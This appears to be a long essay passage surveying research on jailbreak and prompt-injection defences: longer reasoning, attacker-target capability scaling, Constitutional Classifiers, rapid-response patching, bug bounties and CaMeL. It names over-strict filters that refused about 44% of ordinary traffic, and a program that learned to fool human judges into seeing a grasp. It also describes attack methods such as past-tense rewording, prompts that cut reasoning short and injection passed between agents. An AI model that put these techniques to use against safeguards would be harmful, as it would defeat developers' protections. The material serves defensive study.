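In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether letting a model reason for longer makes it harder to attack. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned on the same tasks. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

Many of the tests used arithmetic. The attacker could write anything in a passage of the prompt that the model had been told to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Other tests hid instructions in a web page or used altered images. The researchers tried many-shot attacks, a program that revised its attack up to 25 times, and an unrealistically powerful attack that directly set numbers inside the model.

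For most tasks with a clear right answer, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. Stronger attacks required more reasoning to resist. In a few cases the success rate rose at first, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't identify the attacker's goal. An attacker who could directly set enough of the numbers inside the model still defeated it almost every time.

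The results with human attackers were more modest. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | Success of attacks from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
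| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level, about the same increase in difficulty as Redwood's contractors faced after adversarial training. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable. Copied attacks also succeeded less often with more reasoning, but their success rates hardly differed across levels 3 to 5.

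Longer reasoning did little against requests whose harmfulness was open to interpretation. When the attacking program could reword a harmful request freely, it kept finding versions that the model would answer, usually within a few attempts and at every level of reasoning. Putting requests in the past tense had a similar effect. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers broke no rule. For example, a model asked how people used to get away with plagiarism described common methods in general terms. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't fix a law full of loopholes. That defence is fair, but an attacker who gets useful information through a loophole has still succeeded.

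Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, after which other attacks worked better. The prompt had much less effect on o1-preview, and a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases. In those cases the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause on purpose.

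Later work found that the benefit depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can also become more robust with longer reasoning. But when attackers could read or target the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because some attacks extract them and some models use outside tools while they reason. Developers can't recall open-weight models, and extra reasoning protects these models least because anyone running one can read its reasoning.

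*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, and in the experiments the models that were already robust gained most from further reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, developers can't rely on reasoning to make up for skipping adversarial training.

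### Attackers and targets of different ability

Attackers as well as defenders can use better models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that these models would carry out the attacks. The 29 targets included leading closed models. In four attack programs, the attacking model wrote prompts that resembled human attempts and revised them based on the replies.

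Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. More able models were better attackers, and success against a target dropped quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and mathematics. The researchers suspect that attacking a model successfully depends partly on persuasion.

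They define the gap between attacker and target as

δ = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t)),

where a and t are the two MMLU-Pro scores as fractions. If S is the attack success rate, their typical fitted curve is

log(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

For two equally able models, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. To forecast what will happen to human attackers, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8%. The formula then gives these predictions:

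| Target's score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If the forecast is right, people will gradually lose the ability to jailbreak leading models by hand. But the forecast is very sensitive to small differences in high test scores. Raising the score on a multiple-choice test from 95% to 99% cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of about 15.

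There is also good reason to doubt that the curve applies to people, since the study included no human attackers. A test score is a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, and people learn from each attempt, share what works and can get help from a capable model. In the spring 2025 contest, where people did attack the models, capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in attack success, though the contest probably covered a narrower range of capability, which would make any effect harder to detect.

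Training can matter more than general ability, both for attackers and for the models they target. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Llama 2 also refused some harmless requests, and later Llama models returned to the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may also not fit attackers trained specifically for jailbreaking. The success of Gray Swan's specially trained attacker suggests that this concern was justified, although its attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

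The study implies that a system already in use becomes easier to break even if nobody changes it, because its score stays the same while new attacking models keep improving. The results of a safety test from a year earlier, when attackers had weaker models, may no longer hold. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

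### Cheap attacks on large models

Howe and colleagues measured attacks that search for a new string against each target. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares these with attacks that need hardly any search, counting all the computing each attacker uses. Larger models strongly deterred the compute-heavy attacks that rely on a model's internal workings, such as GCG, but gave minimal protection against ready-made templates. This makes sense because a search has to run the target many times, and each run of a larger model takes more computing, while an attacker with a ready-made template hardly needs to search.

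*Risk Under Pressure* found that an attacker could also use fewer resources by tuning an attack on a smaller model and then using it on the larger one. This weakens the argument that defence will win in the long run, because that argument assumes the attacker has to search on the large model itself. Within a single model, the resources needed for a successful attack also differed by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm, and later stages of safety training didn't always increase them.

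By 2026, Gleave had apparently become more optimistic about defence. The podcast notice *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (Cognitive Revolution, 2026) describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about stopping determined misuse. The occasion was FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the two models that resisted attack there were complete products with filters around them, so scale alone can't be credited for their success.

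The experiments support using larger models and longer reasoning as part of a defence. Both can increase the effort needed to find new attacks, and a larger model needs fewer examples to learn from an attack that developers already know. None of the experiments shows that scale alone removes a whole exploit family. Moving a string to the start of the text, changing the colours of a pattern or rewording an ambiguous request still got around much of the protection.

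## Filters, fast patches and limited permissions

A developer can also defend a model without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. The developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, update the filter when somebody reports an exploit, or limit what the model can do if an exploit succeeds. Filters are part of the reason experts now need hours to break some models' safeguards on biology. But four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were filters.

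### How Anthropic builds its filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's filters against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

Each filter is a language model trained to recognise harmful text. The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate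 further attacks. The team adds a large amount of harmless text to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, the team can write a new rule and generate examples before anyone has attacked.

One filter reads the user's message. A second estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A jailbreak therefore has to get past the first filter, get the model to comply and produce an answer that gets past the second. In a sample of prompts from human attackers, 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the first filter added and 0.5% with both filters.

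### Two tests with human attackers

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype for two months. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got six answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, counting all of that person's reports together.

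Sharma and colleagues use this result to estimate the protection against a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, because the attacker can retry failed steps or look them up elsewhere, and a partial answer may be enough for some steps.

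The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, so it was too strict to use. The team then built more lenient filters that needed less computing. Against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, these cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

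A public challenge in February 2025 tested filters of this kind with questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

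The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the filters on what it found.

### The 2026 successor

Later testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters. Some requests looked harmless to the input filter, and some answers looked harmless when read without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single filter that reads each answer together with the request.

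The attacks that got past the old filters also made the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. But the difference between those two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces performance less.

The new filter needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the team put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a filter built from a small language model. The system then combines the two scores:

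final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × filter's score.

The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

Training the probe was harder than it sounds. Each training conversation had a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge a conversation while it is still going on. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for recognising this. The team therefore weighted each token t by

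exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_s) over all tokens s),

where z_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid it.

The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

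| System | Computing, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

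The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The same page reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate from early 2025. In the table, the final system refused slightly more often than the two versions before it.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. It had about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the first system. But if attempts on both systems were equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this large in the final system's favour would arise by chance about one time in seven. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But nobody in the same program had found one for the previous version either, and experts outside the program did, with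 considerable effort and automated tools.

These tests also suggest that much of the 2025 prototype's strength came from refusing so many requests. When Cunningham and colleagues set the same two-filter design to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary requests, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. The two tests used different questions and models, so strictness may not explain the whole difference.

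### From one reported exploit to a new filter

A filter that eventually fails may still be good enough if the developer can repair it before the exploit does much harm. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well such repairs generalise. Their cycle has four steps:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak in its records or receives a report of one.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes many similar ones for other harmful requests.
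3. The developer retrains the filter on these variants, mixed with harmless messages.
4. The developer puts the new filter in front of the model, which stays the same.

The researchers used six jailbreak families, including many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, and made up to 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each. They tested each repair on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions the filter had not seen, such as a many-shot attack with more examples.

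With only one observed example from each attack family, the best method cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same type and by 93.6% on altered versions. That left 0.4% of the starting success rate for the first group and 6.4% for the second, which is about 16 times as much. The method hardly increased refusals of harmless messages. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

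Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks of both kinds got through the best filter. With all 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each family, about 1.3% did. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less consistently.

The repaired filter generalised much better than KataGo did after training on ring positions, but its test was also easier. Peng and colleagues had chosen the altered attacks in advance, so nobody reworked them against the repaired filter. KataGo's repairs also did well until somebody trained a new attacker against them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew about the repair method might design attacks around it.

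A fast patch helps most when an attacker needs the exploit for a long time. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the attacker can get five a day. A patch after three days leaves the attacker with 15. If the project needs only one answer, the same patch comes too late. The developer also can't start on a patch until it knows about the exploit, and an attacker who uses the exploit quietly may delay its discovery for a long time.

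### A patch for Fable 5

Anthropic went through a similar cycle in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Poireault reports that the resulting US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, and Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a filter trained to block the reported behaviour.

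Anthropic says the technique had given access only to routine defensive security work, which its filters block as a precaution. If so, the episode shows how quickly the company could respond but is a poor test of how much harm a patch can prevent. Anthropic reported a success rate of over 99% for the new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, but that figure doesn't show how many variants would get through.

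Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters against new threats.

Blocked requests to Fable 5 went to the older Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic has since made the more capable Opus 5 the fallback for biology requests. With a fallback, a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would, but they still don't get the model they chose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the patch, independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, including every prompt on one benchmark.

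### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report exploits, which gives the developer a chance to start patching before a criminal uses them. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a new bounty for jailbreaks that let people use Fable 5 for hacking. It also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is and decide how developers should respond.

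Bounties can also uncover mistakes in the software around a filter. During the 2025 program, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had recognised the harmful answers, but an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Testing the filter alone would have missed this error.

An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, because the people a developer most needs to worry about may not have taken part. Participants also work toward whatever earns the payment. In the 2025 program, some answers scored among the highest because they were very long or addressed a milder version of the question, and Sharma and colleagues considered many of them much less useful than you would expect from their scores.

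A report helps only if the developer acts on it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article from December, reports a researcher's claim that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about it. This is one person's account, but it illustrates a delay that laboratory tests of patching leave out.

### Separating instructions from data

Filters and patches are meant to stop exploits from working. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is designed to limit the damage when a prompt injection fools a model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two language models.

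In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
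3. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, which an outsider could have written.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks this record against a set of security rules. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the system can ask for approval.

If the email also contains hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages, the privileged model never receives those instructions, and the quarantined model can't forward anything. The quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the check in the last step is meant to catch. Rewording the instructions wouldn't help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising them.

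The design makes agents less capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this in systems where a main agent gives work to specialised ones. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before any model has read the data. An ordinary agent can try something new when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in the plan.

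On a second benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for defences of this kind, also reports that few attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and that task performance varied a lot between models.

These rates alone are weak evidence about a determined attacker. No attack in the second benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design rules out certain actions regardless of the injected text, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

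### Attacks outside CaMeL's guarantee

All the attacks that still succeeded in that benchmark exploited the way one agent passed text to another. The main agent included material from an untrusted source in its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. In a separate demonstration, the same problem led a system to send job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each of its three agents used CaMeL.

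Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this gap exists in practically any such system with several agents and an untrusted source. They closed it by making agents send untrusted material through a separate channel that the next agent's privileged model can't read. After this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

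Other weaknesses remain:

- **Choice between planned actions.** If the plan contains two possible actions, injected text can influence which one the agent takes.
- **False information.** Injected text can corrupt a summary or an address without changing the plan. The security rules are meant to stop the harmful consequences, but the benchmark tests ran without any such rules, so they measured protection only against unplanned actions.
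- **Errors in the records.** The interpreter sometimes treats a value as trusted although it depended on untrusted data.
- **Tired users.** Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and Willison worries that people who see constant requests for approval will start to approve everything.

The same principle doesn't necessarily protect systems in another setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL for agents that run commands on a computer, and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken with adaptive attacks in 2025, did reduce them. The result for the gate applies only to this simplified version. The gate may not have helped because a single command can do many different things, which makes it hard to separate safe actions from harmful ones.

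### How the three compare

| | What a new variant must overcome | Cost to ordinary users | Use with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | The filter and the model's own refusals, while still producing a useful answer | About 0.05% of traffic refused in Anthropic's latest published test | Possible, but whoever runs the model can remove them |
| Fast patches | A filter trained on similar attacks, before the next update | Sometimes more false alarms | Possible, but whoever runs the model must install them |
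| CaMeL | Limits on which actions the agent can take and where data can go | Fewer completed tasks, rules to maintain and requests for approval | Possible if the model can write reliable plans |

A new variant of an exploit is most likely to work against filters and patches, because both depend on a trained model recognising it. To get past CaMeL, an attacker has to find a harmful action that the plan and the rules allow, or a fault in the interpreter. But CaMeL only addresses prompt injection, by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. It doesn't block a user's request for help with a weapon, because it treats that request as a trusted instruction.

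Filters, fast patches and limited permissions can all technically work with open-weight models. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected were open-weight, and so was the filter in front of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so it needs no access to the weights and no special training.

Whether the protection stays in place depends on who runs the model. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can filter its customers' requests and update the filter at any time. Someone who downloads the same model to get help with a weapon can leave the filter out. With prompt injection, the person running the model is usually the one who would be harmed, so they have a reason to keep the protection. CaMeL therefore suits open-weight models better than jailbreak filters do, although the five models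 in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests were all closed, and the weaker ones generally lost more of their ability to complete tasks.

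## What the freedom to redesign is worth

When somebody finds a weakness in an AI system, its developer can retrain the system, change its architecture, put filters around it or take away some of its permissions. This design flexibility is the basis of an argument that weaknesses in AI matter less in the long run than weaknesses in people:

1. Developers can change any part of an AI system, while human minds stay largely as they are.
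2. Once developers know about a weakness, they can change the system so that the weakness disappears.
3. A weakness in an AI system is therefore temporary, while a weakness in people is lasting.

The idea that AI has an advantage in being easy to change is older than today's chatbots. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, described how a program that can alter its own code might make thousands of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test them for a long time and delete the ones that hadn't improved. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included "editability" in a list of ten such advantages. He points out, in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, that software is much easier to experiment with than a living brain. Much of a brain's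 architecture never changes after birth or changes only slowly.

Sotala and Bostrom each list ways digital minds might become more capable than people, and neither list covers exploits in AI systems. Sotala comes closest when discussing errors in human reasoning, which make people easier to manipulate and have led them into scams serious enough to crash a national economy. A digital mind might rewrite the faulty reasoning or never have it.

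Sotala also pointed out that most of the advantages depend on minds being easy to understand as well as easy to change, but that it may be hard to predict a whole mind's behavior from that of its parts. Neural networks have this problem. KataGo's developers could change any number in its network, but nobody knew which changes would make it judge rings correctly. They could only train it on examples, which didn't teach it the general rule.

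### What redesign has removed

Developers reliably remove the exact exploit that people found. KataGo's first repair stopped the original ring attack completely, and most of the popular ChatGPT jailbreak prompts of 2023 were nearly useless within eight months. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

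Exploit families are harder to remove than individual exploits. Training on past-tense requests taught a chatbot to refuse new requests in the past tense, and filters retrained on a few jailbreaks stopped most altered versions of them. But nobody reworked those attacks against the repaired systems. When researchers reworked attacks against repaired versions of KataGo and Gemini, variants of the old attacks worked.

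There is no good evidence that redesign has made any general-purpose system impossible to exploit. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The essay predicted that attacks from 2020 would probably fail on the systems of 2040, but that newer attacks might well succeed. The evidence since fits this prediction, although some attacks now take much more work.

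Developers also have to use this freedom. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attacker could spend $58 to develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every dangerous field FAR.AI tested. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type that other companies already had defences against. The weakness in Grok 4.5 lasted because its developer had not adopted those defences.

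### How long a system stays open

If attackers find a new exploit whenever developers fix the old one, a system can be open to attack most of the time even though no single exploit lasts. A simple model shows how this depends on the speed of the attackers and the developers.

Suppose an expert finds an exploit, uses it until the developer patches it, and then immediately starts looking for another. Each search takes time S and each patch takes time P. The system is open for P hours out of every P + S, so

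share of time open = P/(P + S).

The table uses the UK AI Security Institute's search times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, along with two invented patch times.

| Time to find an exploit | Patch takes one day | Patch takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 12.5% |

Fast patching helps most when exploits take a long time to find. If the expert needs only ten minutes to find an exploit, a developer who cuts the patch time from a day to an hour still leaves the system open to attack 86% of the time. If the expert needs seven hours, the same improvement reduces the open time from 77% to 12.5%. The developer therefore needs both fast patches and a system that takes a long time to break.

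The attacker's workload changes even more. With ten-minute searches and one-day patches, the expert searches for about 25 seconds per hour of access. With seven-hour searches and one-hour patches, each hour of access takes seven hours of searching, about 1,000 times as much.

These figures are only an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- **Every search takes the same time.** A good patch could make the next search slower by removing a whole exploit family, while better attack methods could make it faster.
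- **The expert stops searching while an exploit works.** Suppose instead that the expert keeps looking, finds exploits at random times averaging seven hours apart, and the developer has to patch each one separately. The system is then open about 97% of the time with one-day patches and 13% with one-hour patches.
- **There is only one expert.** If ten equally skilled experts search independently, again with random search times, one of them will find an exploit after 42 minutes on average. One-hour patches then leave the system open to somebody 59% of the time.
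- **The developer learns of each exploit immediately.** If it takes a week to notice, a one-hour patch leaves the system open for 169 of every 176 hours, or 96% of the time.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. An attacker has good reason to keep a useful exploit secret, and even people who want to report one may have trouble doing so. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers work in this field and are campaigning for better reporting channels, but readers can easily check the gaps they describe against the companies' published rules.

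Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because developers don't routinely publish how long their fixes take, and some make researchers sign agreements that can keep even repaired jailbreaks secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix.

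Conventional software suggests that a system can become much safer even if it still has flaws. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious vulnerabilities, but most attackers can no longer find them. In the model's terms, search has become slow enough for patches to make a difference.

### People as fixed targets

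Human minds are less fixed than the argument assumes. A Go novice can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, with no change to the brain's architecture. People can therefore fix some of their own weaknesses more thoroughly than developers have fixed the same ones in KataGo.

People can also put protections around themselves. Sotala gives the example of organisations that use peer review to catch biased reasoning, although working in groups introduces its own errors. A bank that delays a large transfer protects its customer much as a filter protects a model, without making the customer harder to fool.

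Some human weaknesses have lasted even though people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. Cults, for example, still persuade some members to give up their possessions, freedom and even lives. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites this to argue that human-level intelligence isn't enough to make a mind robust. It also suggests that people may have weaknesses like those that pixel changes exploit in image classifiers, but that these are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is difficult to inspect.

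People are therefore partly protected because searching for exploits against them is slow. A con artist who fails can't reset the victim's memory and try a slightly different story, but someone attacking a language model can do this thousands of times by starting new conversations. The attacker can also practise on one copy of the model and use the result on all the others, whereas people differ from one another. Easy copying, another advantage on Bostrom's list, also helps developers, who can update every copy they host at once, while teaching millions of people to recognise a new scam can take years.

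AI could speed up the search for human weaknesses. In one experiment the essay mentions, people judged a program's attempts to grasp an object, and the program learned to look as if it had grasped the object when it hadn't. Rewarding whatever the judges approved was enough to expose a flaw in their perception that nobody had set out to find. A program that talked to millions of people and learned from their reactions might find other weaknesses in the same way. If that happened, people's inability to redesign their own minds would matter much more than it does now.

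### Which kinds of redesign have worked

The freedom to redesign covers several kinds of change, and they have achieved very different things.

| Change | Against the known exploit | Against new attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples of attacks | Stopped the original ring attack on KataGo | A new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits | More refusals of harmless requests in some chatbots |
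| New architecture | The original ring attack rarely beat the transformer | A retrained attacker won most games | A new training run, and weaker play with the same amount of search |
| New training method | After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all earlier attackers | A new ring attack won 42% of games at 65,536 visits | Much more computing to find attacks than to train against them |
| Outer protections | Retrained filters block most copies of a reported jailbreak | Experts still find jailbreaks, but some take hours | False alarms and constant upkeep |
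| Fewer permissions | CaMeL stops injected text from adding actions to the plan | Attackers must misuse permitted actions or find faults in the system | Fewer completed tasks |

Adding examples, changing the architecture and changing the training method all depend on the network learning a rule that covers attacks it hasn't seen. In Go, none of the three produced such a rule. Protections outside the model have done more to slow attackers down. Developers can also patch them faster, because they can retrain a filter without changing the model behind it. Limits on what the system is permitted to do are the most effective way to contain a successful attack.

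The comparison isn't entirely fair. Researchers gave the Go attackers months of processor time, while CaMeL has mostly faced weaker attacks. Real products also combine several kinds of protection. UK AISI, the institute behind the 10-minute and 7-hour figures, credits the improvement to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Davies thinks the field is still far from stopping dedicated attackers.

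The Go researchers also haven't tried some promising changes. Tseng and colleagues mention DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego with a method that approximates a Nash equilibrium. Stratego has about 10^175 times as many lines of play as Go, so the method can work on very large games. A Go program trained this way might discover strategies such as the ring attack during training and learn to beat them.

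Another suggestion is to keep updating a system while somebody is attacking it. Every successful attack in Tseng and colleagues' experiments relied on training against a frozen copy of KataGo. A defender that changed during the attack would be a harder target, but it would also learn from games the attacker controlled. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that an attacker could use this influence to teach the system something harmful.

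### The cost of keeping the option open

To keep the freedom to redesign, a developer has to host the model, watch for attacks, maintain a way to report them and keep people available to fix the flaws they exploit. Users can't run the model privately, and an update may break something they rely on. Some ways of making a model easier to change also help attackers. UK AISI notes that letting customers train a hosted model further can create weaknesses that are hard to prevent.

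Robust systems can also be worse at their ordinary work, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls a "robustness tax". In 2022, the image-recognition method with the best guaranteed protection against small changes to a picture got 84% of unaltered pictures right, an accuracy that networks without such protection had reached four years earlier. The version of KataGo with nine rounds of extra training also became slightly weaker at normal play, even though Go should in principle be free of this trade-off, because answering an opponent's attacks is part of playing well.

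Every redesign also makes some earlier test results out of date. Successive Anthropic models failed on mostly different requests, so a developer who replaces a model may trade weaknesses it knows about for ones it hasn't found yet.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer repair the copies. In the patching model, P becomes unlimited, and the share of time open approaches 100% no matter how long the first search took.

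Developers therefore have to protect such a model before release. UK AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. This differs from refusal training because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. It is still unclear how precisely developers can do this, or how well it works in practice.

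The option also loses value over time for companies that keep their weights private. Developing a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so somebody may eventually release one without good safeguards. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay widespread misuse and give governments and others time to prepare.

### Exploits as a tool against a misbehaving AI

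So far, being able to repair systems easily has been an advantage, because the attackers were people trying to misuse them. Participants in a 2023 exchange about the FAR.AI essay considered the opposite case, in which people might need an exploit to control an AI working against them.

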